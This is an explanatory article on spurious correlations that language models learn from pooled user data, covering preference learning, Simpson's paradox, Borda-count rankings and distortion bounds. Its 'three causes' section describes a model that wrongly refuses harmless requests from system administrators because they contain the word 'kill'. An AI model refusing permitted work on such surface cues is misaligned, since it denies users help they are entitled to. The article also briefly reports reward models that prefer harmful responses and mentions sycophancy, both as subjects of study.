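# Spurious correlations learned from pooled training data that fail for particular user groups

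## How a pattern can hold overall and fail within a group

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between two things where neither causes the other. Language models learn such links from their training data along with useful ones. Developers usually train one model on prompts and feedback from many kinds of people, so a pattern can hold across the pooled data but be absent or reversed in some groups. People in those groups get worse answers, even though the model's average score looks fine.

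A user group here means people whose prompts or wishes differ systematically from other people's by language, place, expertise, habits of use or chosen settings. Pooled data are training data combined from several such groups, with no label showing each example's group.

### Where users enter the training of an assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting model can continue any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next steps for ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated kind of answer more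 likely. OpenAI chooses these signals by considering, among other things, correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers.

Many of the qualities people want, such as tone or politeness, are hard to write down as a single correct response. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives this as a reason not to rely on fine-tuning alone. Preference training instead uses judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers can fit a reward model (a second model that scores answers) to those judgements and use its scores in reinforcement learning, or they can adjust the assistant directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation. Current recipes typically combine fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, according to *WildTrace* (2026). *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an openly published model trained with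 fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning.

User prompts can enter at each of these later stages. The Olmo 3 data mix, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces, takes 302,406 of its roughly 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 30,248 of its roughly 150,000 preference pairs from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with a chatbot. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct loop at Meta, where users' conversations with its social chat models on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger supply prompts for fine-tuning those models, material for annotators to rank, and prompts for reinforcement learning. The reward models take as input the system prompt, the character's instructions and the conversation so far. No separate field gives the user's group, though the conversation often contains clues to it.

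Feedback represents a narrower range of uses than prompts do. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on the heart reactions that people left on messages from Meta's assistant. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, and the hearts clustered in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. Someone who uses the assistant for spreadsheets contributes very little to this kind of data.

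The makers of the leading closed models disclose less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that interactions with ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex may be used for training, subject to opt-outs, and that the data is multilingual with "strong English coverage". It gives no breakdown by kind of user. Anthropic (2026) states that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user data obtained through feedback, bug reports or explicit permission. Because people differ in how readily they opt out or give feedback, a group's share of the training data may not match its share of the users.

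### The mixture and what training minimises

Pooled data have a simple mathematical form:

p(x) = Σ_g share_g · p_g(x)

Here x is one training example, meaning a prompt, an answer and any judgement attached to it. p_g(x) is the probability of that example within group g, and share_g is the group's fraction of the data; the shares add up to one. *Mind the GAP* (2024) uses the same form for the data a model receives after training, with the same groups but different weights, unknown in advance. This change in weights is one kind of distribution shift, a difference between the prompts a model was trained on and those it receives in use. The shift can be severe for an individual user even if the overall mix never changes, because a person in group g draws every prompt from p_g, as if that group's share were one and all the others zero.

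A core feature is a property of a prompt or answer that makes the answer right or good, such as the sum being correct or the reply addressing the question. A spurious feature goes along with good answers in the training data but does not make them good. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses the common example of an image classifier that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them and then fails on a cow in the desert. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) describes a simple model in which the core attribute agrees with the correct label in every example, the other attributes agree with it only with some probability, and the proportions of the subgroups change between training and test. No single attribute determines the quality of a chatbot's answer this reliably, but a core feature stays informative when the mix of groups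 changes, while a spurious one may not.

Standard training makes no use of this distinction. Average-loss training (the textbooks call it empirical risk minimisation) chooses the model weights that minimise the mean error over all examples. Jiang and colleagues write this as an average over groups, which in the notation above is

L = Σ_g share_g · L_g

where L_g is the mean error in group g. Each group's error counts in proportion to its share, and any feature that lowers the sum is welcome, core or spurious. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model serves worst, does not appear in the formula.

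### Simpson's paradox

Pooling data can blur a pattern, and it can also produce an overall pattern that fails within a group. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer collects approval ratings from researchers and casual users and records whether each answer contained citations.

| | With citations | Without citations |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 480 of 800 approved (60%) | 140 of 200 approved (70%) |
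| Casual users | 40 of 200 approved (20%) | 240 of 800 approved (30%) |
| Pooled | 520 of 1,000 approved (52%) | 380 of 1,000 approved (38%) |

Citations are associated with a 10-point drop among both researchers and casual users, but with a 14-point rise in the pooled row. Anyone who saw only the pooled row would conclude that citations please people, which is false for both groups.

Group membership produces the reversal. Researchers approve of answers 40 percentage points more often than other users, with or without citations, and they received 80% of the answers with citations but only 20% of those without. This 60-point difference in the researchers' share raises pooled approval of answers with citations by 24 points (60% of 40). Citations lower approval by 10 points within each group, which leaves a pooled rise of 14 points. The pooled effect becomes positive whenever the researchers'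 share is more than 25 points higher among answers with citations. If each group had received 500 answers of each kind, pooled approval would have been 40% with citations and 50% without, the same 10-point drop as within each group.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951, though Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had noticed similar effects around 1900. *De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) gives a real example from a government job-training programme. Participants earned less than non-participants overall, but they earned more both among Black people and among everyone else. Black people had lower incomes to begin with and joined the programme more often, so the pooled comparison largely reflected the difference in who joined.

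Teng and Lin separate two structures that can lie behind such a result. In the job-training figures and the citation table, the groups agree with one another, and the pooled figures mislead only because the groups are unequally represented in the two columns. In other data, the effect itself differs by group. For example, citations might please researchers and annoy casual users, so the pooled figure would be right about one group and wrong about the other. The two structures often occur together. Splitting the data does not always give a truer picture. Sorting users by something the answers had influenced, such as whether they stayed to ask a second question, could bias the comparison within each subset. Expertise is a safer basis for the split because users had it before they saw the answer.

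Nie and colleagues found an important feature of the citation table in production data. The ratio of positive to negative feedback varied widely between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict approval by detecting the kind of use, without assessing the quality of the answer. Partly for this reason, they kept models of user reactions out of direct reinforcement learning and used them only as additional scores when selecting fine-tuning examples.

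A pattern can do harm even without the extreme case of a full reversal within a group. Suppose a model must pick the better of two answers and can rely on only one of two features. The spurious feature picks correctly 90% of the time in a group that makes up nine tenths of the data. In the remaining tenth, where the pattern is absent, it picks correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance. The core feature is harder to read but picks correctly 85% of the time in both groups. Relying on the spurious feature gives 86% accuracy overall and relying on the core feature gives 85%, so average-loss training favours the spurious one. This choice raises overall accuracy by one point but lowers accuracy in the smaller group by 35 points.

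### Three causes of group failure

Poor answers for one group can have quite different origins, and a low score does not reveal which one is at work.

In prompts from the general public, the word "kill" appears more often than most words in requests that an assistant should decline. System administrators use it routinely to mean stopping a program. Both groups want harmless requests answered and dangerous ones refused, and for both the right response depends on the same core feature, what the person is trying to do. A model that relies on the word will therefore wrongly refuse harmless requests from administrators. This is a *misleading cue*: a spurious feature predicts the right answer in one group but not in another, although the right answer depends on the same core features for everyone. Because a single rule can serve both groups, the remedy is to break the link between the word and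 refusal, for instance by adding harmless prompts that contain the word to the training data.

No single temperature scale suits everyone who asks, "How hot should the oven be for roast potatoes?" A cook in Ohio wants 425 degrees Fahrenheit and a cook in Leeds wants 220 Celsius, but the two may type the same words. The groups have *conflicting preferences*, meaning that they want different answers to the same prompt. More data of the same kind does not help, and giving British cooks more weight in training only moves the error to the Americans. The model needs to know something about the user, either from a setting or by asking, or it has to give both temperatures.

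A tenant who asks in Faroese for help with a letter to a landlord may get a clumsy letter because the model was trained on too little Faroese. This problem, *thin coverage*, differs from a spurious correlation because the tenant wants what any tenant wants and no cue misleads the model. The remedy is more examples, either collected or synthetic. OpenAI reports using synthetic data in languages and domains where specialised training data are comparatively scarce.

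Research on image and text classifiers categorizes these failures slightly differently. *Change is Hard* (2023) distinguishes four types of shift between training and test data: an attribute correlates with the label only in training, some attributes are rare, some labels are rare, or an attribute is missing from training. The first corresponds to a misleading cue, and rare or missing attributes correspond to thin coverage. None of the four corresponds to conflicting preferences, presumably because the correct label for an image doesn't depend on who is looking at it.

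It can be hard to tell whether a real failure comes from a misleading cue or from too little data. Nie and colleagues found that their model often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi, and that the reward model was biased towards English answers to Hindi prompts. English answers may have tended to be better across the pooled data, which would make English a misleading cue, or there may have been too few Hindi comparisons. After the team added fine-tuning and preference examples based on the failures, along with more preference pairs to correct the reward model, the failure rate on a hard test set fell from 75% to 1.5%. New Hindi examples address both problems, so the improvement doesn't show which one caused the failures.

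### What "spurious" means

Researchers use "spurious" in different senses. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, because it arose by chance or because a third factor drives both variables. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 4% relied on that meaning. More often, researchers objected that the correlation does not generalise to new data (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), is harmful (28%), or is one a human would not use (18%); a paper could count in more than one category. One of their examples is a system that detected pneumonia partly from a metal token that technicians place on the patient. The token appears in the corner of the chest X-ray, and its position varied between hospitals. All four objections apply to this system, but they would call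 for different tests and repairs.

Bell and Wang conclude, with good reason, that whether a correlation counts as spurious depends on what the developer intends and is rarely a property of the data. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night are correlated because the moon affects both, so the correlation is spurious by the statistical definition, yet it is stable and could be used to make decent predictions. The strictest definition that *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) lists for language processing treats every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, which would include the correlation between "excellent" and a favourable film review.

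Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, tested that strict proposal on a toy grammar. A word can correlate with a label even if changing the word would not change the label, and a word that does affect the label can be uncorrelated with it. Because almost every feature of a text correlates with the label to some degree, Eisenstein argues that someone who knows the subject has to decide which correlations are a threat. The citation table illustrates the same point, since its pooled row contains no sign of the problem.

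From here on, "spurious" still means a feature that accompanies good answers in the training data but does not make them good. This is close to the causal sense, because the test is whether changing only that feature would change the answer's quality. Bell and Wang's point still applies, so "good" has to mean good for somebody. Fahrenheit is a core feature for the cook in Ohio because it helps make the answer useful, even though the cook in Leeds has no use for it.

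## What one model learns from groups that want different answers

Cooks in Ohio want oven temperatures in Fahrenheit, while cooks in Leeds want them in Celsius. A model trained on pooled questions from both groups has to answer both, and the scale it uses depends on what share of the cooks in the training data are American.

### The pooled prediction

The calculation is easiest for a model that predicts a number, such as the ideal length in words of an answer to prompt x. Write f_g(x) for the average length that members of group g want, and p(g | x) for the probability that someone who types x belongs to group g. Without a group label, the model has to make one prediction f(x) for everyone who types x. If training penalises squared errors, the part of the average loss that depends on this prediction is

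Σ_g p(g | x) · (f(x) − f_g(x))²

The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to f(x) is zero, which gives

f(x) = Σ_g p(g | x) · f_g(x)

The best pooled prediction is an average of the groups' answers, each weighted by the chance that a member of that group is asking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the equivalent result for models that predict how useful an answer is. If the input omits something that affects usefulness, least-squares training converges to the usefulness averaged over whatever is missing.

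Bayes' rule supplies the weights:

p(g | x) = share_g · p_g(x) / Σ_h share_h · p_h(x)

A group's influence on an answer depends on its share of the data and on how often its members type that prompt. Almost everyone who asks how to kill process 4312 is administering a computer, so administrators determine the answer even if they supply only one training example in a thousand. Small groups are therefore at a disadvantage mainly on the prompts they share with larger groups.

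Fine-tuning uses a different loss, which rewards the model for assigning high probability to the example answer, but the same reasoning applies to the probabilities of whole answers. If Americans type three quarters of the oven questions, a perfectly fitted model answers in Fahrenheit three quarters of the time, rather than averaging the two numbers to get about 374 degrees. The cook in Leeds gets the wrong scale in three attempts out of four, or every time if the software always picks the most probable answer. Neither a larger model nor more data from the same mixture would help, because p(g | x) stays the same.

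A model that minimises average loss behaves as though it had estimated which group the user belonged to and weighted the possible answers accordingly. It can do this without any part of the network corresponding to a list of groups.

### Long and short answers

In this invented example, group A supplies 90% of the prompts and group B the other 10%, and both groups send the same mix of prompts. Members of A prefer the longer of two answers 70% of the time, and members of B prefer it 20% of the time. The pooled preference for the longer answer is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20% = 65%. The table gives the percentage of users who get the answer they prefer under four ways of responding.

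| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always longer | 70% | 20% | 65% |
| Always shorter | 30% | 80% | 35% |
| Longer 65% of the time | 56% | 41% | 54.5% |
| Longer for A, shorter for B | 70% | 80% | 71% |

A model that imitates the pooled preferences in proportion, as a well-fitted fine-tuned model would, produces the results in the third row. Further training to win as many comparisons as possible moves it to the first row, which raises overall satisfaction from 54.5% to 65% but halves B's. Compared with the first row, knowing the group would add only six points to overall satisfaction, since B is small, but would quadruple B's.

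The prompt itself may contain hints about the group. Let q be the chance, given everything in the prompt, that the user belongs to B. The chance that this user prefers the longer answer is then

0.7 · (1 − q) + 0.2 · q = 0.7 − 0.5q

which falls below one half only when q exceeds 0.4. (The threshold is below one half because B's preference, 80 to 20, is stronger than A's, 70 to 30.) Before the model takes any hint into account, the odds that the user belongs to B are 1 to 9. A probability of 0.4 corresponds to odds of 2 to 3, which are six times as high. By Bayes' rule, a cue multiplies the odds by the ratio of its frequencies in the two groups. The model therefore switches to short answers only for a cue that is more than six times as common in B's prompts as in A's.

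Suppose the cue is writing entirely in lower case, and 30% of B's prompts and 6% of A's have it. A lower-case prompt then has a 36% chance of coming from B, so although the cue is informative, the best pooled answer is still the longer one. If only 3% of A's prompts were in lower case, the chance would be 53% and lower-case prompts would get short answers. Assuming that preferences within each group don't depend on whether people type in lower case, B's satisfaction would rise from 20% to 38%. The other 70% of B's prompts lack the cue and would still get longer answers. Members of A who typed in lower case would get short answers, which most of them don't want.

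In this way, a conflict between groups can produce a spurious feature. In the pooled data, users who type in lower case tend to want short answers, but typing in lower case doesn't make a short answer better. A model that relies on this correlation will predict the wrong preference for anyone whose typing is unusual for their group.

The smaller B's share of the prompts, the more common a cue must be in B relative to A to change the model's answer. With these preferences, the required ratio is two thirds of A's share divided by B's share. If B supplied 2% of the prompts, a cue would have to be about 33 times as common in B as in A. If B supplied more than 40%, the model would give short answers by default, and members of A would need a cue to get the answers they prefer.

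### Preference comparisons and the Borda count

Preference training has a further difficulty, because a comparison records which answer won but not how much it mattered to the person choosing. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. In the length example, the pooled preference of 65% gives the longer answer a lead of 0.62. The reward model would learn the same lead from a single group whose members all slightly preferred longer answers.

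Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences people's judgements but is not an input to the reward model. The user's group is one example, and the instructions that an annotator received are another. They prove that standard preference learning with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from the theory of voting. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other candidate answers:

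BC(a) = average over b of P(a person chosen at random prefers a to b)

The theorem holds because training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted total of wins matches its total in the data. Every answer is compared with the same set of answers (counting a comparison with itself as half a win), so its predicted total rises with its score. An answer with more actual wins must therefore have a higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. The small penalty that developers often add for large scores does not affect the ranking.

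A vote among five people shows how this ranking can put an answer first that doesn't have the highest average benefit. Three beginners and two experts ask how to back up a laptop, and they vote on three candidate answers. The invented numbers give each person's benefit from each answer on a scale of 0 to 10.

| | Each of 3 beginners | Each of 2 experts | Average benefit | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
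| Step-by-step guide | 10 | 4 | 7.6 | 60% |
| Summary | 5 | 6 | 5.4 | 70% |
| One-line answer | 0 | 5 | 2.0 | 20% |

The guide has the highest average benefit and beats each of the other answers by three votes to two. But the summary has the highest Borda count, because all five people prefer it to the one-line answer. A reward model trained on these comparisons would rank the summary first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preference learning can order answers differently from average benefit even when the majority agrees with average benefit on every pair.

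If the developer had left out the one-line answer, the guide would have ranked first. The ranking of two answers can depend on a third that hardly anyone wants. The beginners could also have made the guide win by lying. If all three had claimed to prefer the one-line answer to the summary, the summary's Borda count would have dropped to 40%, leaving the guide first with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who know how their judgements will be used have a reason to lie in this way.

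Borda count uses only the order of each person's benefits, so it treats the experts' narrow range, from 4 to 6, the same as the beginners' range from 0 to 10. This can hurt a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gains a little convenience, and some poorer students never learn how they could afford college. But if intense preferences counted for more, a few people with extreme wishes could decide the answer for everyone.

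Comparisons alone are not always enough to determine which answer has the highest average benefit. If the experts' benefits were ten times as large, at 40, 60 and 50, every comparison would come out the same, but the summary would now have the highest average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic learning method always recovers the order of average benefits from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

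Preference learning does rank answers by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each answer independently, and the shape of that variation meets a mild condition. Ordinary carelessness among annotators may come close to this. Differences between groups usually won't, because someone who dislikes one long answer tends to dislike other long answers too.

### Learning a spread of scores

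Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a beats b becomes

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Disagreement shows up as a wide spread. If answer a leads by two points and both standard deviations are 0.5, it should win more than 99% of comparisons. If a's standard deviation is 3, it should win only about 74%. An answer that does well against some strong rivals but loses surprisingly often to weak ones will therefore get a large σ. A second version of the method predicts probabilities for a fixed set of possible scores. Neither spread is meant to represent a shortage of data, and it need not shrink as more comparisons arrive.

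The test used a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model's input did not show which criterion applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect of this omission with r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers account for. Calculated from means and standard deviations, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined, which showed that information was missing.

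They then tried prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response to a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. With the fixed set of scores, ranking answers by their average score raised the figure to 32.1%, while ranking them by a pessimistic score, the first percentile of the range, reduced it to 13.4%. Accuracy in judging ordinary helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

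A pessimistic ranking suits this dataset because one of the two criteria is meant to flag harm, but it is less useful when people disagree about length. It favours answers that nobody strongly dislikes, so A and B might both receive something of medium length. A wide spread also doesn't show who disagrees. It could come from two user groups, two sets of instructions, or annotators whose mood changed, and a developer would have to look at the examples to find out.

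### Three groups of simulated raters

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tried to measure the harm from pooling directly. They simulated three groups of 20 raters. One group preferred concise answers of 20 to 35 words, another preferred detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, and the third preferred technical, formal answers of 40 to 60 words. Each rater followed their group's preference 80% or 85% of the time. The raters produced 971 comparisons on 20 prompts.

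A single reward model trained on the pooled comparisons agreed with 46.9% of the judgements of raters left out of its training data. The researchers sorted the data into three clusters without using the group labels and trained a separate reward model on each cluster. Agreement rose to 67.9% overall, and within the three groups it rose from 41.2% to 68.8%, from 56.2% to 63.5% and from 40.3% to 73.1%. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

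The pooled formula predicts the direction of the result, but the size is hard to interpret. If the test judgements come from the same mixture as the training data, the best possible single model must agree with at least half of them, because it can pick the more common choice on every pair. A score of 46.9% therefore reflects a poor fit, or chance in a small test set (a quarter of the raters is only 15 people), as well as any loss of accuracy from pooling. The reward models were also simple logistic regressions on fixed numerical summaries of the texts, and no language model was trained.

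All three groups had 20 raters, so the middle group's advantage can't have come from having more members. Gopinadh and colleagues nevertheless call one group the majority and the other two minorities, and conclude that pooling lets majorities dominate. A single scoring rule may simply have fit the middle group's taste more easily. The experiment does illustrate that incompatible tastes are hard to serve with one reward model, and that past choices can partly reveal a missing group label.

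When real people can accept more than one answer, they often disagree less sharply than these simulated ones. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. They based the prompts on local debates where culture, religion or region might matter. On 79% of 107 prompts, two or more judges accepted each of at least two answers, so picking a single winner would discard an answer that most of the judges accepted. They illustrate how such answers can differ with the question of when Malaysia became independent. One can argue for 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or for 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

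The 79% figure is weaker evidence of cultural division than it appears. The judges approved 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If each approval had been an independent random draw at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The study does show that people who would choose differently in a forced comparison may be content with the same answer. On such prompts, one model can serve several groups with little loss to any of them, if training favours an answer they all accept.

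### The case for pooling

The theorem about Borda count shows that preference training can miss the highest average benefit, but not by how much. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss as *distortion*, which is the best average benefit any single model could achieve divided by the average benefit the trained model achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users may get half the average benefit that was possible.

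In their model, each person has a benefit between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses between answers according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. A number β, the same for everyone, sets how reliably choices follow benefits. When β is 1, someone comparing a perfect answer with a worthless one picks the perfect one 73% of the time. When β is 4, this happens 98% of the time. With one comparison per person, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

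(β / 2) · (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

This comes to 1.08 when β is 1, about 2.07 when β is 4 and 5 when β is 10. The guarantee gets worse as choices become more reliable because the choices then show less about how much people care. A person who cares little about a difference sometimes picks the worse answer, and over many people the frequency of such choices shows how much is at stake. If everyone always picked their favourite, a mild preference would look the same as a strong one.

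Gölz and colleagues found that standard preference training can do far worse than this limit. It fits the scores of what they call a "mythical user", who best explains everyone's choices but need not resemble any real user. Developers then usually restrict how far the model may move from its starting point, the reference model. Under that restriction, the distortion can grow exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit if the two answers in each comparison are sampled in a correlated way.

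In 2026, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, offered a defence. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers. Oko and colleagues show that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers that people compared and the answers the reference model tends to write. In the backup example, comparisons full of one-line answers can make the summary look better than the guide, even if the model would rarely write a one-line answer, because an answer's score depends on its opponents. They describe the mismatch by a number B, an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probabilities in the two collections. In a representative setting, the distortion grows roughly as β times B. When the collections match, it is of order β, the same order as the best any method can guarantee.

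The defence relies on several assumptions. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) explain in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the favourable result holds in the limit of infinitely many comparisons and requires both answers in each comparison to come independently from the reference model. Training also has to clip the reward model's scores, capping extreme values before using them, and everyone's choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same β. A developer could roughly satisfy the sampling condition by collecting fresh comparisons of the reference model's own answers, but reusing comparisons of other models' answers might not satisfy it.

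Even when all of this holds, "of order β" allows a considerable loss, because the theorem guarantees only that the trained model's average benefit is at least some constant divided by β, times the best possible average. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the matched case as "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model", which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. Still, the result shows that differences between users do not by themselves make preference training collapse on average, and developers can limit the damage by choosing which answers people compare.

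For user groups, the more important limitation is that distortion compares the trained model with the best *single* model. In the length example, always answering at length is the best single policy, so if satisfaction is the benefit, its distortion is 1, the best possible value. Yet group B is satisfied only 20% of the time when it could be satisfied 80% of the time. Brodkey and colleagues give a simpler case with two answers and two equally common types of people. Each type gets a benefit of 1 from a different answer and nothing from the other. Any policy that ignores the type yields an average benefit of one half, while a policy that uses it can yield 1. A utilitarian, who cares only about the average, would therefore also want the model's answers to depend on who is asking.

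When preference training falls short of the best average outcome, the shortfall affects groups unequally, and some can gain from it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) represents a model's effects as a list of numbers and each person's preferences as weights on those effects. Moving from the best average outcome to the one preference training produces hurts people whose weights point in the same direction as the lost effects and benefits people whose weights point in the opposite direction.

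Brodkey and colleagues compared average benefit with benefit to each group, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one comparison per person, generated from the ratings, and measured benefit with other people's ratings. The two pooled methods were relatives of standard preference training that look for the mix of options hardest to beat in a head-to-head comparison. Both gave people more benefit on average than a random coffee would, but gave several subgroups less. For whichever group fared worst in a run, the distortion relative to that group's own best mix averaged 1.28 and 1.25 with the pooled methods. It averaged 1.12 when coffee was served at random and 1.08 with a method that used group membership, including age bands and levels of coffee expertise.

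The second test had a different outcome. Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen invented people and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue, two of which were factually wrong. Picking an answer at random gave the worst group a distortion of 1.74. Pooling reduced this to about 1.36, and a method with access to the groups reduced it to 1.07. The invented people liked different styles, but the wrong answers were rarely anyone's favourite. Pooling helps most when groups share a strong preference. In the coffee test, their shared preferences were weaker, and a random choice was already fairly good for everyone.

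### Predicting grades from mixed examples

A language model can also receive pooled examples in its prompt. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested several models this way, using a student dataset altered to produce Simpson's paradox. Students who studied more had higher grades across the whole dataset (a correlation of 0.63) but lower grades within each subgroup (about −0.96). The models saw some students' records and grades, then had to predict another student's grade from 0 to 10.

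When the examples came from the student's own subgroup, the typical error (root mean square error) was between 0.2 and 0.25 points. It more than doubled, to between 0.5 and 0.65, when the examples came from a mixture of subgroups, and rose to between 1.2 and 1.5 when they came from a different subgroup. The models could therefore pick up the negative trend when the examples showed it clearly.

Examples from the wrong subgroup did more harm than mixed ones, even though grades fell as study hours rose in every subgroup. The likely reason is that subgroups with longer study hours also had higher grades, so extending one subgroup's downward line to students who studied more would predict grades that were much too low. Mixed examples gave at least some indication of the general level of grades.

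The models in this test learned from a prompt while their weights stayed fixed, so the test does not measure how training on pooled data affects a model. It does show that these models, now more than a year old, did not make up for unsuitable examples by reasoning longer. Their errors stayed about the same as their reasoning grew from roughly 100 to 20,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

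## Why training settles on easy cues in the prompt

In an earlier example, the model relied on a spurious feature because it gave 86% accuracy overall, compared with 85% for the core feature. But models also learn to rely on spurious features when the core feature alone would always give the right answer. Researchers first explained this using small image classifiers, and have since looked for the same behaviour in language models.

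### Simple features come first

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) gave an early demonstration using artificial data in which a simple feature and several complex ones could each predict the label. A feature counted as simpler if a classifier using it alone could separate the labels with a boundary made of fewer straight pieces. The trained networks relied entirely on the simplest feature. Scrambling it reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex features had no effect. Adding more complex features to the data did not reduce this reliance.

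Training reduces whatever error remains, so once a model has learned one feature that predicts the answer well, little error is left to drive it to learn another. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) applies this reasoning to text. A model can often predict the next word from a familiar phrase, a sentence pattern, the style or the topic. Its loss falls as soon as it learns to use one of these cues, even if it has learned nothing about the meaning.

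Language models learn crude statistics early. *Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, reports that their first predictions follow how common each word is, and that they soon learn which word tends to follow which. The paper also raises the possibility that training favours whatever occurs most often, and that simple patterns may just happen to be common. If so, the largest group's habits would have an advantage in pooled data even when they are not simple.

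Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a condition for the spurious feature to be learned first. Let α be the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the right answer, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the spurious and core features. The spurious feature comes first if

β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c

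The factor 2α − 1 is the share of examples in which the spurious feature points to the right answer, minus the share in which it points to the wrong one. The core feature always points to the right answer, so its strength is not reduced in this way. A spurious feature that agrees with the right answer 90% of the time is learned first if it is more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature. If it agrees only 60% of the time, it has to be more than five times as strong, and at 50% it can never be learned first.

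When the condition holds, the model does better than guessing on examples that fit the pattern and worse than guessing on the exceptions for a period early in training. Fazla and Hashemi also observed the difference in speed in a network that learned to tell water birds from land birds. The background's contribution to the network's output levelled off much sooner than the bird's.

The theorem describes only the start of training, in a simplified setting where a very wide network behaves almost like a linear model. It also leaves the two strengths as unknown numbers, so it doesn't show which cues in a prompt are strong. The experiments used only images.

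Simplicity bias can also help when the core feature is the more prominent one. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared two optimisers, the algorithms that use a model's errors to adjust its weights, ordinary stochastic gradient descent and Muon, which learns both features at the same time. The models had to recognise handwritten digits in images that also contained a spurious pixel. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent did better because it learned mainly the digit. When the pixel was bright, gradient descent learned mainly the pixel, and Muon did better.

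### Which cue wins

One way to compare the strength of two cues is to train a model on data where they always occur together. If all the code is written in Spanish and all the prose in English, either feature is enough to sort the examples. After fine-tuning on such data, the small language model Qwen3-1.7B sorted by language, so it put Spanish prose with the code and English code with the prose.

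Experiments in 2026 repeated this contest for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features. The results fit a simple scheme that gives each feature a single number, its *feature strength*, like a chess player's rating. The difference between two features' strengths predicts which one the model will follow. The prediction was right 92% of the time for pairs left out of the calculation.

The strongest features included a passage's language and the spelling of words with digits in place of letters, both of which are visible throughout the passage. The weakest included whether the passage was false, harmful or sycophantic. The ranking also held in checks with reward models and direct preference optimisation.

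Feature strength does not always determine which feature the model uses. When one class contained confident, happy passages and the other hedged, sad ones, the model sorted by mood. When the moods were swapped, it sorted by confidence. AI agents ran much of this work and nobody reviewed the code in detail, so the general ranking deserves more trust than any single figure.

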